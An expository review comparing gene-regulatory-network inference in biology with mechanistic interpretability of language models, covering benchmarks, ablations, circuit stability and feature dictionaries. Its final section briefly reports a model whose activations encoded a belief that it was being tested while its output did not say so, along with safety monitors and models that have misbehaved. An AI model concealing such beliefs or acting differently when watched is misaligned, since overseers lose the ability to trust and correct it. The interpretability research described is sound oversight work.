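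A confirmed prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if a rival explanation predicts the same result. The theory that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong correctly predicts that removing it will stop the game again, but so does the theory that the transistor carries out an instruction the game needs. To test between them, the researcher needs a case where they predict different results, such as a fourth game that uses the same instruction.

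### Blind competitions in biology

Biologists have tested network inference methods in public competitions. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* traces these competitions to 2006, when three researchers founded the Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods, or DREAM. The organizers give teams a dataset and score their predicted networks against a reference network that the teams haven't seen.

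When the data are simulated, every connection in the true network is known. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* describes how Daniel Marbach made the data for the third competition, DREAM3. He took pieces of the known gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, wrote equations for how each gene's expression changes, and simulated knockouts, knockdowns and responses to changes in the environment. He then added a little normally distributed noise to imitate measurement error.

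The result of the competition may have depended on the type of noise in the data. Methods are usually scored by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the average share of correct arrows as one goes down a team's ranked list. On the first of the 100-gene networks, the winning method scored 0.694 and the runner-up 0.209. *ENNET*, a paper on a later method, says the winner is believed to have made a strong assumption that the noise was normally distributed. Later competitions used different noise, and the same method came seventh in DREAM4.

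DREAM5 combined simulated and real data. According to *TIGRESS*, whose authors took part, the organizers revealed which dataset was simulated only after the teams had submitted their networks. *Harnessing Diversity towards the Reconstructing of Large Scale Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that the three scored networks had 1,643 genes for the simulation, 4,511 for *E. coli* and 5,950 for yeast. *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks* lists the AUPR of several methods on each network, including some developed after the competition.

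| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENNET | 0.438 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| PORTIA | 0.383 | 0.110 | 0.028 |
| TIGRESS | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| GENIE3 | 0.288 | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| ARACNE | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.020 |

ENNET was the best of these five methods on simulated data and the worst on both real datasets. On yeast, no method did much better than chance, with AUCs between 0.512 and 0.537. Networks in real cells may be harder to infer, but the reference networks for them are also incomplete, so some arrows scored as wrong may be correct.

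No method was best in every competition, but combining the predictions of many teams typically did about as well as the best single entry, even when some of those predictions were poor. This is useful because a biologist with a new dataset doesn't know in advance which method will suit it.

Sometimes an arrow is missing because its effect leaves no trace in the data, so no algorithm can recover it. *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* gives an example from simulated knockouts of every gene in DREAM4's 100-gene networks. About 90% of the missed effects involved a gene with several regulators, where the others could compensate for the loss of one. Single ablations miss inputs to an OR gate for the same reason.

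### Scoring a network without a reference

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that uses real cells and has no complete reference network. It draws on more than 200,000 perturbed cells from the data of Replogle and colleagues, covering knockdowns of 622 genes in K562 cells and 383 in RPE1 cells. A fifth of the cells are held out for testing.

For each predicted arrow from A to B, the benchmark compares B's expression in cells where A was knocked down with its expression in control cells. The main score is the average distance between these two distributions over all predicted arrows, so networks whose arrows correspond to large effects score higher. A second score, the omission rate, is how often knocking down A significantly changes B in random pairs of genes with no predicted path from A to B. At the usual 5% significance level, even a perfect network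 would have an omission rate of about 5%.

Methods that used the knockdown data did no better overall than methods that used only undisturbed cells. For example, GIES, which extends the older algorithm GES to use interventions, did not outperform GES on either cell line. The top-ranked method on each cell line did not come from causal theory. GRNBoost, a tree-based method like GENIE3, ranked first on K562, and Sortnregress, which relies on differences in how much each gene's expression varies, ranked first on RPE1. The best interventional method, DCDI-G, ranked second on one cell line and third on the other.

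Knockdowns could still be informative despite these results. Most of the algorithms couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues divided the genes into groups and joined the resulting networks. This rules out arrows between groups and turns genes in other groups into hidden confounders. Knockout data clearly helped PORTIA on DREAM5. Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2025) report in *The CausalBench Challenge* that the winners of a later competition on the benchmark significantly outperformed the earlier methods, so those methods hadn't made the best use of the data.

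A better score does not guarantee a better network. In a chain from A to B to C, a false direct arrow from A to C raises the score because knocking down A changes C. Chevalley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect direct effects to be stronger on average. The benchmark also holds out cells but not knockdowns, so every perturbed gene appears in both the training and the test data. A method could probably score well by listing the gene pairs with the largest changes in the training cells, but that list would show total effects rather than direct ones. A stricter test would withhold every cell with a particular knockdown and check whether the network predicts the response.

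### Deep models and linear baselines

"Virtual cell" models are neural networks that predict how a cell's gene expression will respond to a perturbation. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber found in 2025 that these models predicted the response of individual genes no better than simple linear models did. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* (2026), Alwani and Wang tested whether the predictions were good enough for reconstructing networks.

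One study gave predictions from four models, including Geneformer, to four network-inference algorithms, including inspre. It used three Perturb-seq datasets and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The baseline was a sparse linear regression fitted only to undisturbed cells. The three models from before 2025 did not significantly outperform this baseline. STATE, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, clearly did. However, its $F_1$ score, which combines the share of predicted connections that are real with the share of real connections found, was only 0.462, and more than half of the real connections were still missing.

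Alwani and Wang found that the models predict similar, widespread responses to different perturbations. Such predictions can look accurate because some genes respond to many kinds of disturbance, as they seemed to in Kendiukhov's test of Geneformer's attention. But reconstructing a network depends on the differences between responses. Alwani and Wang adjusted the sizes of the predicted effects to match the real ones, which closed only about 40% of the gap in network recovery. They attribute the rest to errors in how the genes' responses vary together.

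A useful baseline therefore leaves out the information that a method is supposed to use. For example, a method that is supposed to use interventions can be compared with a model fitted without them, and a list of features that supposedly affect one another can be compared with a random list of the same length.

### Known interactions in simulated genomes

A simulation can also test whether researchers can recover interactions from a trained network. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) used 10,000 simulated individuals with 64 positions in the genome, each of which had one of two variants, coded as −1 or 1. Every position interacted with exactly one partner. The simulated trait was

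$$P = \sum_i \beta_i x_i + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the additive effect of position $i$ and $\beta_{ij}$ is its interaction with partner $j$. There were five traits, ranging from one with no interactions to one in which additive effects accounted for only 12% of the genetic variance.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the traits, then calculated how sensitive each prediction was to each position. If the network has learned the formula, this sensitivity is

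$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = \beta_i + \beta_{ij}\, x_j.$$

For example, let the additive effect be 0.5 and the interaction 0.2. The sensitivity is then 0.7 in individuals whose partner variant is 1 and 0.3 in individuals whose partner variant is −1. If both values are equally common, the average sensitivity is 0.5, the additive effect, and the variance is 0.04, the square of the interaction.

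The trained network explained at least 97% of the variance of each trait in new individuals. The average sensitivities matched the true additive effects extremely closely. Their variances followed the true interactions but were about 20% too small, which makes the implied interaction effects about 11% too small. So the calculation found which positions interacted without testing any pairs. Comparing sensitivities across the four combinations of variants at each pair of positions then identified the partners.

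This test is very favourable because the data in the main experiment had no noise, the positions varied independently, and both variants were equally common. If 90% of individuals had the partner variant 1, the average sensitivity in the example would be 0.66 instead of 0.5, so part of the interaction would look like an additive effect. The test also covers only the relationship between the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not identify which hidden neurons compute the interactions.

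The variance calculation might still be useful for circuits. Researchers could remove random sets of attention heads and compute how sensitive the output is to each remaining head. A head whose sensitivity changed a lot between sets would be a good candidate for an interaction. Researchers could then focus their pair ablations on such heads.

### Circuits with known answers

Interpretability researchers can build transformers whose circuits they know in advance. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a human-written program into a transformer's weights, so the programmer knows which component carries out each step. Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small networks that also had known circuits.

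A method needs to succeed on such networks, but success there is only weak evidence that it will work on trained ones. Compiled transformers tend to be much tidier than trained ones, because they keep different variables in separate directions and have no backups unless the program includes them. ENNET's results on simulated and real gene networks show that a ranking from artificial data can transfer very poorly to real data.

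Nobody knows the complete correct circuits in ordinary language models, so researchers mostly score a circuit by how well it reproduces the whole model's behaviour. On MIB, a 2025 benchmark, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) had the best average score. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients at several points between a clean and a corrupted prompt. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC, an automated search that removes connections one by one, worked much better on their copying task. In models with at least 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%.

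The score also depends on which connections the researchers corrupt. Suppose a head has 200 outgoing connections, and the circuit includes one of them. A strict test keeps that connection and corrupts the other 199. A more lenient test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as standard, keeps all 200 because the head is in the circuit. When they tested the connections shared by all their circuits in the model Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test than under the strict one.

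### How much a circuit depends on the sample

A circuit is an estimate from a limited set of prompts, so a different set may give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

Each connection in GPT-2 small was first patched exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With the faster gradient estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

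They then made 100 new datasets for each task by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They extracted a circuit from each dataset and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in at least one circuit}}.$$

The average over all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have this score if they shared about 72. Newly generated datasets gave a higher average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. The difference is still puzzling, since new prompts should usually change an estimate at least as much as resampled ones. The researchers paraphrased prompts for only two of the three tasks, so the averages cover different tasks,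 which may explain part of the difference.

The choice of settings mattered even more. One task was to complete a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. On this task, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so this measure gave almost no reason to prefer either.

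Some of the other instability is less worrying because the circuits didn't work, and it isn't surprising that they failed in different ways under different settings. On the Mary-and-John task, the same Llama model's circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Averaged over all models and tasks, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model 44% of the time.

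Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average Jaccard index from at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits that varied just as much but worked well. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again. The model had to repeat the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that sampled words according to their frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

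Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for the same band and 0.366 for different bands. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the connections could conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

One test of this used connections that appeared in only one condition. Alone, these connections gave 0% accuracy. Adding them to the connections shared by every condition improved accuracy on their own condition, but it improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions for their condition. They look much more like interchangeable routes than specialized ones.

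Repeated extractions support this interpretation. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a given condition. Yet when the researchers tested circuits on a different sample of prompts, accuracy changed by less than 2% on average in every model. ACDC may keep a different one of several redundant routes each time, as such searches do at an OR gate.

To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signaled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models. In these models, the same procedure found differences in both the connections and what the circuits could do. This positive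 control makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing, but the tests could still have missed an advantage of up to about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they could not detect specialization among the features inside a component.

A low Jaccard index is therefore a good reason to doubt claims about particular connections, but it isn't enough to show that two circuits work differently. A high index doesn't show that a circuit is right, because a biased method can make the same mistake on every sample. To find the stable part of a circuit, researchers can keep only the connections that appear in most extractions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this also raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

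### Choosing controls and replicates

A test's difficulty depends heavily on its control. Each of the 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections, but such sets often don't form a path from input to output. Random sets that do form such paths and use similar layers would be a harder control. Gong and colleagues used this kind of matching for conditional co-ablation, comparing the name movers with wrong sets of heads that did similar damage.

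Replicates also need to match the claim. Researchers can resample the prompts to measure how much a circuit depends on them, but to find out whether another training run would produce the same circuit, they have to train the model again from a different starting point, as Baker and colleagues did with their small transformer.

Pooling results from different models can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Across 75 circuits from five models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's relative size and the share of its connections that appeared in every condition, but within individual models the correlation averaged 0.01. The pooled correlation came almost entirely from differences between the models, so the circuits did not provide 75 independent pieces of evidence.

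Researchers can easily test a circuit on held-out perturbations because ablations take little compute. If they found the circuit using single ablations, they can use it to predict the effects of ablating pairs of components, then run those ablations to check. Ablating pairs would reveal components that back each other up. Researchers should also compare the predictions with the sum of the single effects, because a circuit that predicts no better than this sum doesn't explain how the components interact.

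A competition like DREAM could make such tests blind. The organizers could train models with planted circuits, including some with backups, and let teams run a limited number of ablations. They would then score each team on the circuit it submitted, to check whether it had found the right parts, and on its predictions for ablations it had not run, to check whether it understood how the parts worked together.

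## Where cells and neural networks differ

Teams in a DREAM competition to infer a gene network all start with the same nodes, the genes, though they may disagree about the arrows between them. The organizers of a similar competition for language models would first have to decide what the nodes are. This difference affects every method borrowed from biology, as do differences in what researchers can measure, how much results depend on context, and how the two kinds of system originated.

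### Choosing the parts

A gene is a physical stretch of DNA. Its boundaries can be unclear, since some genes overlap, but two laboratories that knock out *RAD18* in yeast disable the same gene.

Attention heads and neurons are as well defined as genes, because the model's design fixes them, but they may not be useful units. If a neuron has several unrelated functions, ablating it disrupts all of them, much as knocking out several genes at once would. Features are supposed to solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder learns them as a set of directions, called a dictionary, but a different training setup gives a different dictionary. According to Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, the directions overlap so much in practice that nobody can find one canonical dictionary.

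A dictionary that looks sensible may not reflect anything the model has learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points to similar results in neural networks, where sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

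Overlap between features also makes it hard to remove one at a time. In a two-dimensional example, feature 1 points along $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and feature 2 along $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both directions have length 1, and their overlap (the dot product) is 0.6. If feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, the activation is $2f_1 + f_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$. Suppose later components read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The table shows two ways to remove feature 1.

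| | Activation | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Subtract $2f_1$ | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Remove everything along $f_1$ | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |

Subtracting $2f_1$ doesn't change the strength of feature 2, but it lowers feature 2's reading by more than half. Removing everything along $f_1$ lowers the reading further because it also deletes part of feature 2. If the behaviour then changed, a researcher could not tell which feature was responsible.

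Miller and colleagues show how this disturbance grows. If a researcher changes feature $j$ by $\delta$, the squared changes in the readings of all the other features add up to

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (f_k \cdot f_j)^2.$$

In the example, this is $4 \times 0.36 = 1.44$, the square of the drop from 2.2 to 1.

A later component could avoid the problem here by reading feature 2 along $(0, 1.25)$, which gives exactly 1 whatever the strength of feature 1. But if there are more features than dimensions, linear readings cannot isolate every feature this way.

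The unavoidable interference may still be small. Miller and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. With that many features, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others must sum to at least $65{,}536/2{,}304 - 1 \approx 27$ on average. Spread evenly, this is an overlap of only about 0.02 with each other feature, and only 20 features can be active at once. Interference becomes a problem when features overlap much more than this minimum.

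The researchers penalized these overlaps while training the dictionary, then fine-tuned Gemma with the dictionary inside it. Whenever the feature for the name "Mike" became active in a problem about writing letters, they swapped it for a feature for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about "Aquaman" instead and still got the right answer, 624 pages. Stronger penalties made such swaps more reliable without reducing accuracy on school mathematics problems. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a model that is easy to study, but it is weaker evidence about the original Gemma, because the researchers had changed the model to suit the dictionary.

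Other researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for the neurons of language models, which they call sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

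Whether a neuron appears to represent unrelated concepts may depend on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

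If this result holds up, interpretability researchers will have a list of parts as fixed as a list of genes, and two laboratories will be able to ablate the same neuron without first agreeing on a dictionary. Single ablations still would not be decisive, because Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A neuron could also add one concept on some prompts and an unrelated one on others, which their 1% figure would not count.

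A neuron that is easy to describe isn't necessarily important. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews an experiment on image classifiers in which neurons that responded selectively to one class of image were, on the whole, no more important than neurons with no clear preference. So for now, having to choose which parts to analyze makes models harder to study than cells, though the difference may be smaller than most researchers believed a year ago.

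### Exact measurements

The clearest advantage of studying a neural network is access. Barrett and colleagues list what researchers can do with an artificial network but not with a brain: measure every unit's response to any input, read all the connection strengths, ablate any unit precisely, compute gradients, and look up all of the training data. Most of these differences also hold between networks and cells.

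Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so a biologist can't measure the same cell with and without a knockdown and has to estimate the effect by comparing two groups. Suppose the knockdown lowers a gene's expression by 0.1, and expression varies between cells with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 cells in each group, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} \approx 0.14$, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 5,000 cells in each group, even before allowing for sequencing errors.

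An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with the ablation and once without. Apart from rounding error, the difference between the two outputs is the exact effect of the ablation on that prompt. The researcher can also save the activations halfway through a run and continue from there in many different ways.

Exact measurements have not made even tiny models easy to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. Their standard for full understanding is strict, and a looser one might be enough for many purposes. But missing data and a large number of possible components cannot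 explain the failure, because a 432-parameter model has neither. This result is discouraging for biologists who hope that better instruments will eventually make cells understandable.

Larger models also remain partly hidden, in part because developers keep the weights of many leading models secret for commercial reasons. Outside researchers can change only the input to these models and observe only the output, whereas a biologist can at least knock out a gene. Methods developed on open models may not carry over to closed ones, a limitation that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes in the recent work on neurons.

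Feature dictionaries leave another gap because they reconstruct activations with some error. Researchers can record every activation, so the gap is in the description rather than the data.

Finally, there are far too many possible experiments to run them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, and for each prompt a researcher could ablate any set of components or replace their outputs with any values. Although each experiment takes a fraction of a second, researchers still have to choose a tiny sample and generalize from it, as biologists do.

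### Cell types and prompts

A person's liver cells and skin cells have almost the same DNA but use different genes, so knocking out a gene can seriously damage one and leave the other unharmed. Replogle and colleagues found that even two laboratory cell lines, K562 and RPE1, can respond quite differently. In a language model, the prompt is analogous to the cell type, because the weights stay the same but different prompts activate different components.

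An effect averaged over prompts can differ from the effect on every individual prompt. Suppose that ablating a head raises the logit margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is 0, so the head looks useless, although it matters on every prompt. Suppose that ablating another head lowers the margin by 4 on a quarter of the prompts and does nothing on the rest. The margin falls by 1 on average, so the head seems to help a little on every prompt, although it helps only on a quarter of them.

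The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If ablating the first head raised the margin by 2 on 90% of the prompts and lowered it by 2 on the rest, the average effect would be $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$, and the head would look harmful.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, modified the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens averages Jacobians, which are matrices of derivatives, over many token positions, but some positions give very noisy derivatives that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey therefore sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a separate matrix to each cluster and combined the matrices with learned weights. The new lens was better at revealing the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. However, the weights mostly served to discard bad clusters, so this is better evidence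 that some contexts spoil an average than that each context needs its own explanation.

Kendiukhov encountered a similar problem when evaluating single-cell models. Attention scores matched known pairs of regulators and targets up to 1.85 times as well when he first grouped the cells by similar state. Grouping them at random did not help.

Biologists have a rough catalogue of cell types, built up over generations, and can say which types they tested, but interpretability researchers have no such catalogue of prompts. Users can also write prompts unlike any researchers tried, so a circuit that explains every test prompt may be irrelevant to the one that eventually causes trouble. testingthewaters points out that unexpected behaviour in new situations was one of the original reasons for studying these models.

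In this respect models are harder to study than cells, but researchers who study models, unlike biologists, can record the exact effect on each prompt and look for groups afterwards instead of guessing them in advance. The 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia could be a starting point. It makes sense to at least publish the spread of an effect along with its average.

### Evolution and gradient descent

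Nearly all the methods work better on modular systems, meaning systems whose parts work fairly independently. Nobody designed the internal mechanisms of a cell or a trained network to be understood. Evolution produced the cell by random mutation and selection. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produced the network by repeatedly adjusting all its weights to reduce the loss. Should we expect either process to produce modules?

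Mellis and Raj (2015), in *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other*, doubt that evolution follows recognizable engineering principles. They describe an experiment from the 1990s in which the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart using at most 100 of the chip's cells. After about 4,100 generations the circuit did this very well, but its design followed none of these principles. Thompson then held constant the output of every cell he could without affecting performance. Five of the remaining cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet they affected its performance, one of them greatly. The circuit apparently relied on physical properties of the chip that engineers normally ignore, and it worked less well on another part of the chip.

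Mellis and Raj's biological example is the gut of the worm *C. elegans*. Worms without the gene *elt-2*, which early experiments suggested was the master regulator of gut formation, still formed a reasonable approximation of an early gut. Removing a second gene, *elt-7*, as well did far more damage, but some normal gut cells remained. A third gene, *elt-4*, may also contribute. Mellis and Raj think it is typical for several genes to share control like this, and that biologists look for single dominant genes partly because they make better stories. Height also depends on many genes, and 180 genetic variants linked to it in humans together explained only about 12.5% of the genetic differences in height.

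Mellis and Raj also note that almost any perturbation changes the expression of many genes, often thousands. This doesn't necessarily mean that genes are densely connected, because a few direct connections can spread a disturbance widely, as in the K562 network that Brown and colleagues inferred. Their method favours sparse networks, though, so the true number of direct connections could be much higher. Mellis and Raj say that they oversimplify on purpose and that many of their arguments are probably wrong in some way.

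Uri Alon makes the opposite case in the textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about 300 proteins regulate about 4,500 genes by switching them on or off. Alon analyses a part of this network with 424 nodes and 519 connections, and looks for motifs, small patterns that occur much more often than by chance. If the connections were random, only about one gene ($519/424 \approx 1.2$) would regulate itself. Far more do, and self-regulation can adjust how quickly a gene responds. Another common motif is the feed-forward loop, in which A regulates C both directly and through B, and which can filter out brief signals or produce a pulse.

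Alon also explains mechanisms that look wasteful. After a ribosome binds a molecule for building a protein, it spends energy on a side reaction and waits before using it. Wrong molecules tend to fall off during the wait. If 1% of the bound molecules are wrong, and a wrong one is 100 times less likely than a right one to stay attached, the error rate falls to about 0.01%.

Critics reply that a textbook contains the mechanisms biologists have managed to explain, so its examples are weak evidence about the rest. The known part of the *E. coli* network may also be biased, because loops and complicated connections are harder to detect. However, a mechanism that nobody has explained yet may still be explainable. The motifs are better evidence than the individual examples, since they come from counting patterns across a whole network. They show that the network is far from random, but a network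 can contain thousands of familiar motifs and still be too complicated to follow as a whole.

It isn't obvious how much of this debate applies to gradient descent. Mellis and Raj acknowledge that evolution favours modular designs in some computer simulations, plausibly because a random mutation is less likely to be disastrous if it affects only one function. Gradient descent has less need of this protection, because it calculates how every weight affects the loss and adjusts them all together. It also has no clear counterpart to a gene that survives or dies out. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) sets out to explain circuits as units of selection that compete to survive training. It concludes that the real problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, which this explanation takes for granted.

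Designers choose some of a transformer's structure, including its division into layers and heads. Cammarata describes improvements in image models that suggest these choices strongly affect how readable the neurons are. Nobody can rerun the evolution of a human cell, but engineers can change a model's architecture and retrain it to see whether it becomes more modular.

A transformer also has no equivalent of Thompson's disconnected cells. Every influence on its output passes through activations that a researcher can record, so an unexplained effect must have a path through the model. This makes it easier to search for causes in a transformer than in a cell, even if the two turn out to be equally complex.

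### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. The team had aimed to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components and working out how they interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

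One tool that fits the new priorities translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Using this on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this general kind, although Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

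The team's former aim closely resembled that of systems biology, so its difficulties are a reason to doubt that knockouts, screens and inferred connections will together provide a complete explanation of a large model. The AlgZoo results are much more direct evidence for this doubt, because they come from attempts to explain particular models. Lindsey's announcement is a decision about priorities, and difficulty was only one reason for it. The decision was also made because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some have behaved badly in ways the company needs to investigate soon.

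Its experience is much weaker evidence about narrower uses of the biological methods. Biologists don't have a complete account of any human cell either, but Replogle and colleagues could still work out what *C7orf26* does. Researchers can likewise test whether a model relies on a particular component by ablating it, without understanding the rest of the model.

Researchers still need such experiments when they translate activations into text, because a description may correctly report information that the model never uses. Training also rewards descriptions for how well the activation can be reconstructed from them, which doesn't guarantee that they are accurate, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. If a description mentions suspicion of being tested, a researcher can change that part of the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes.
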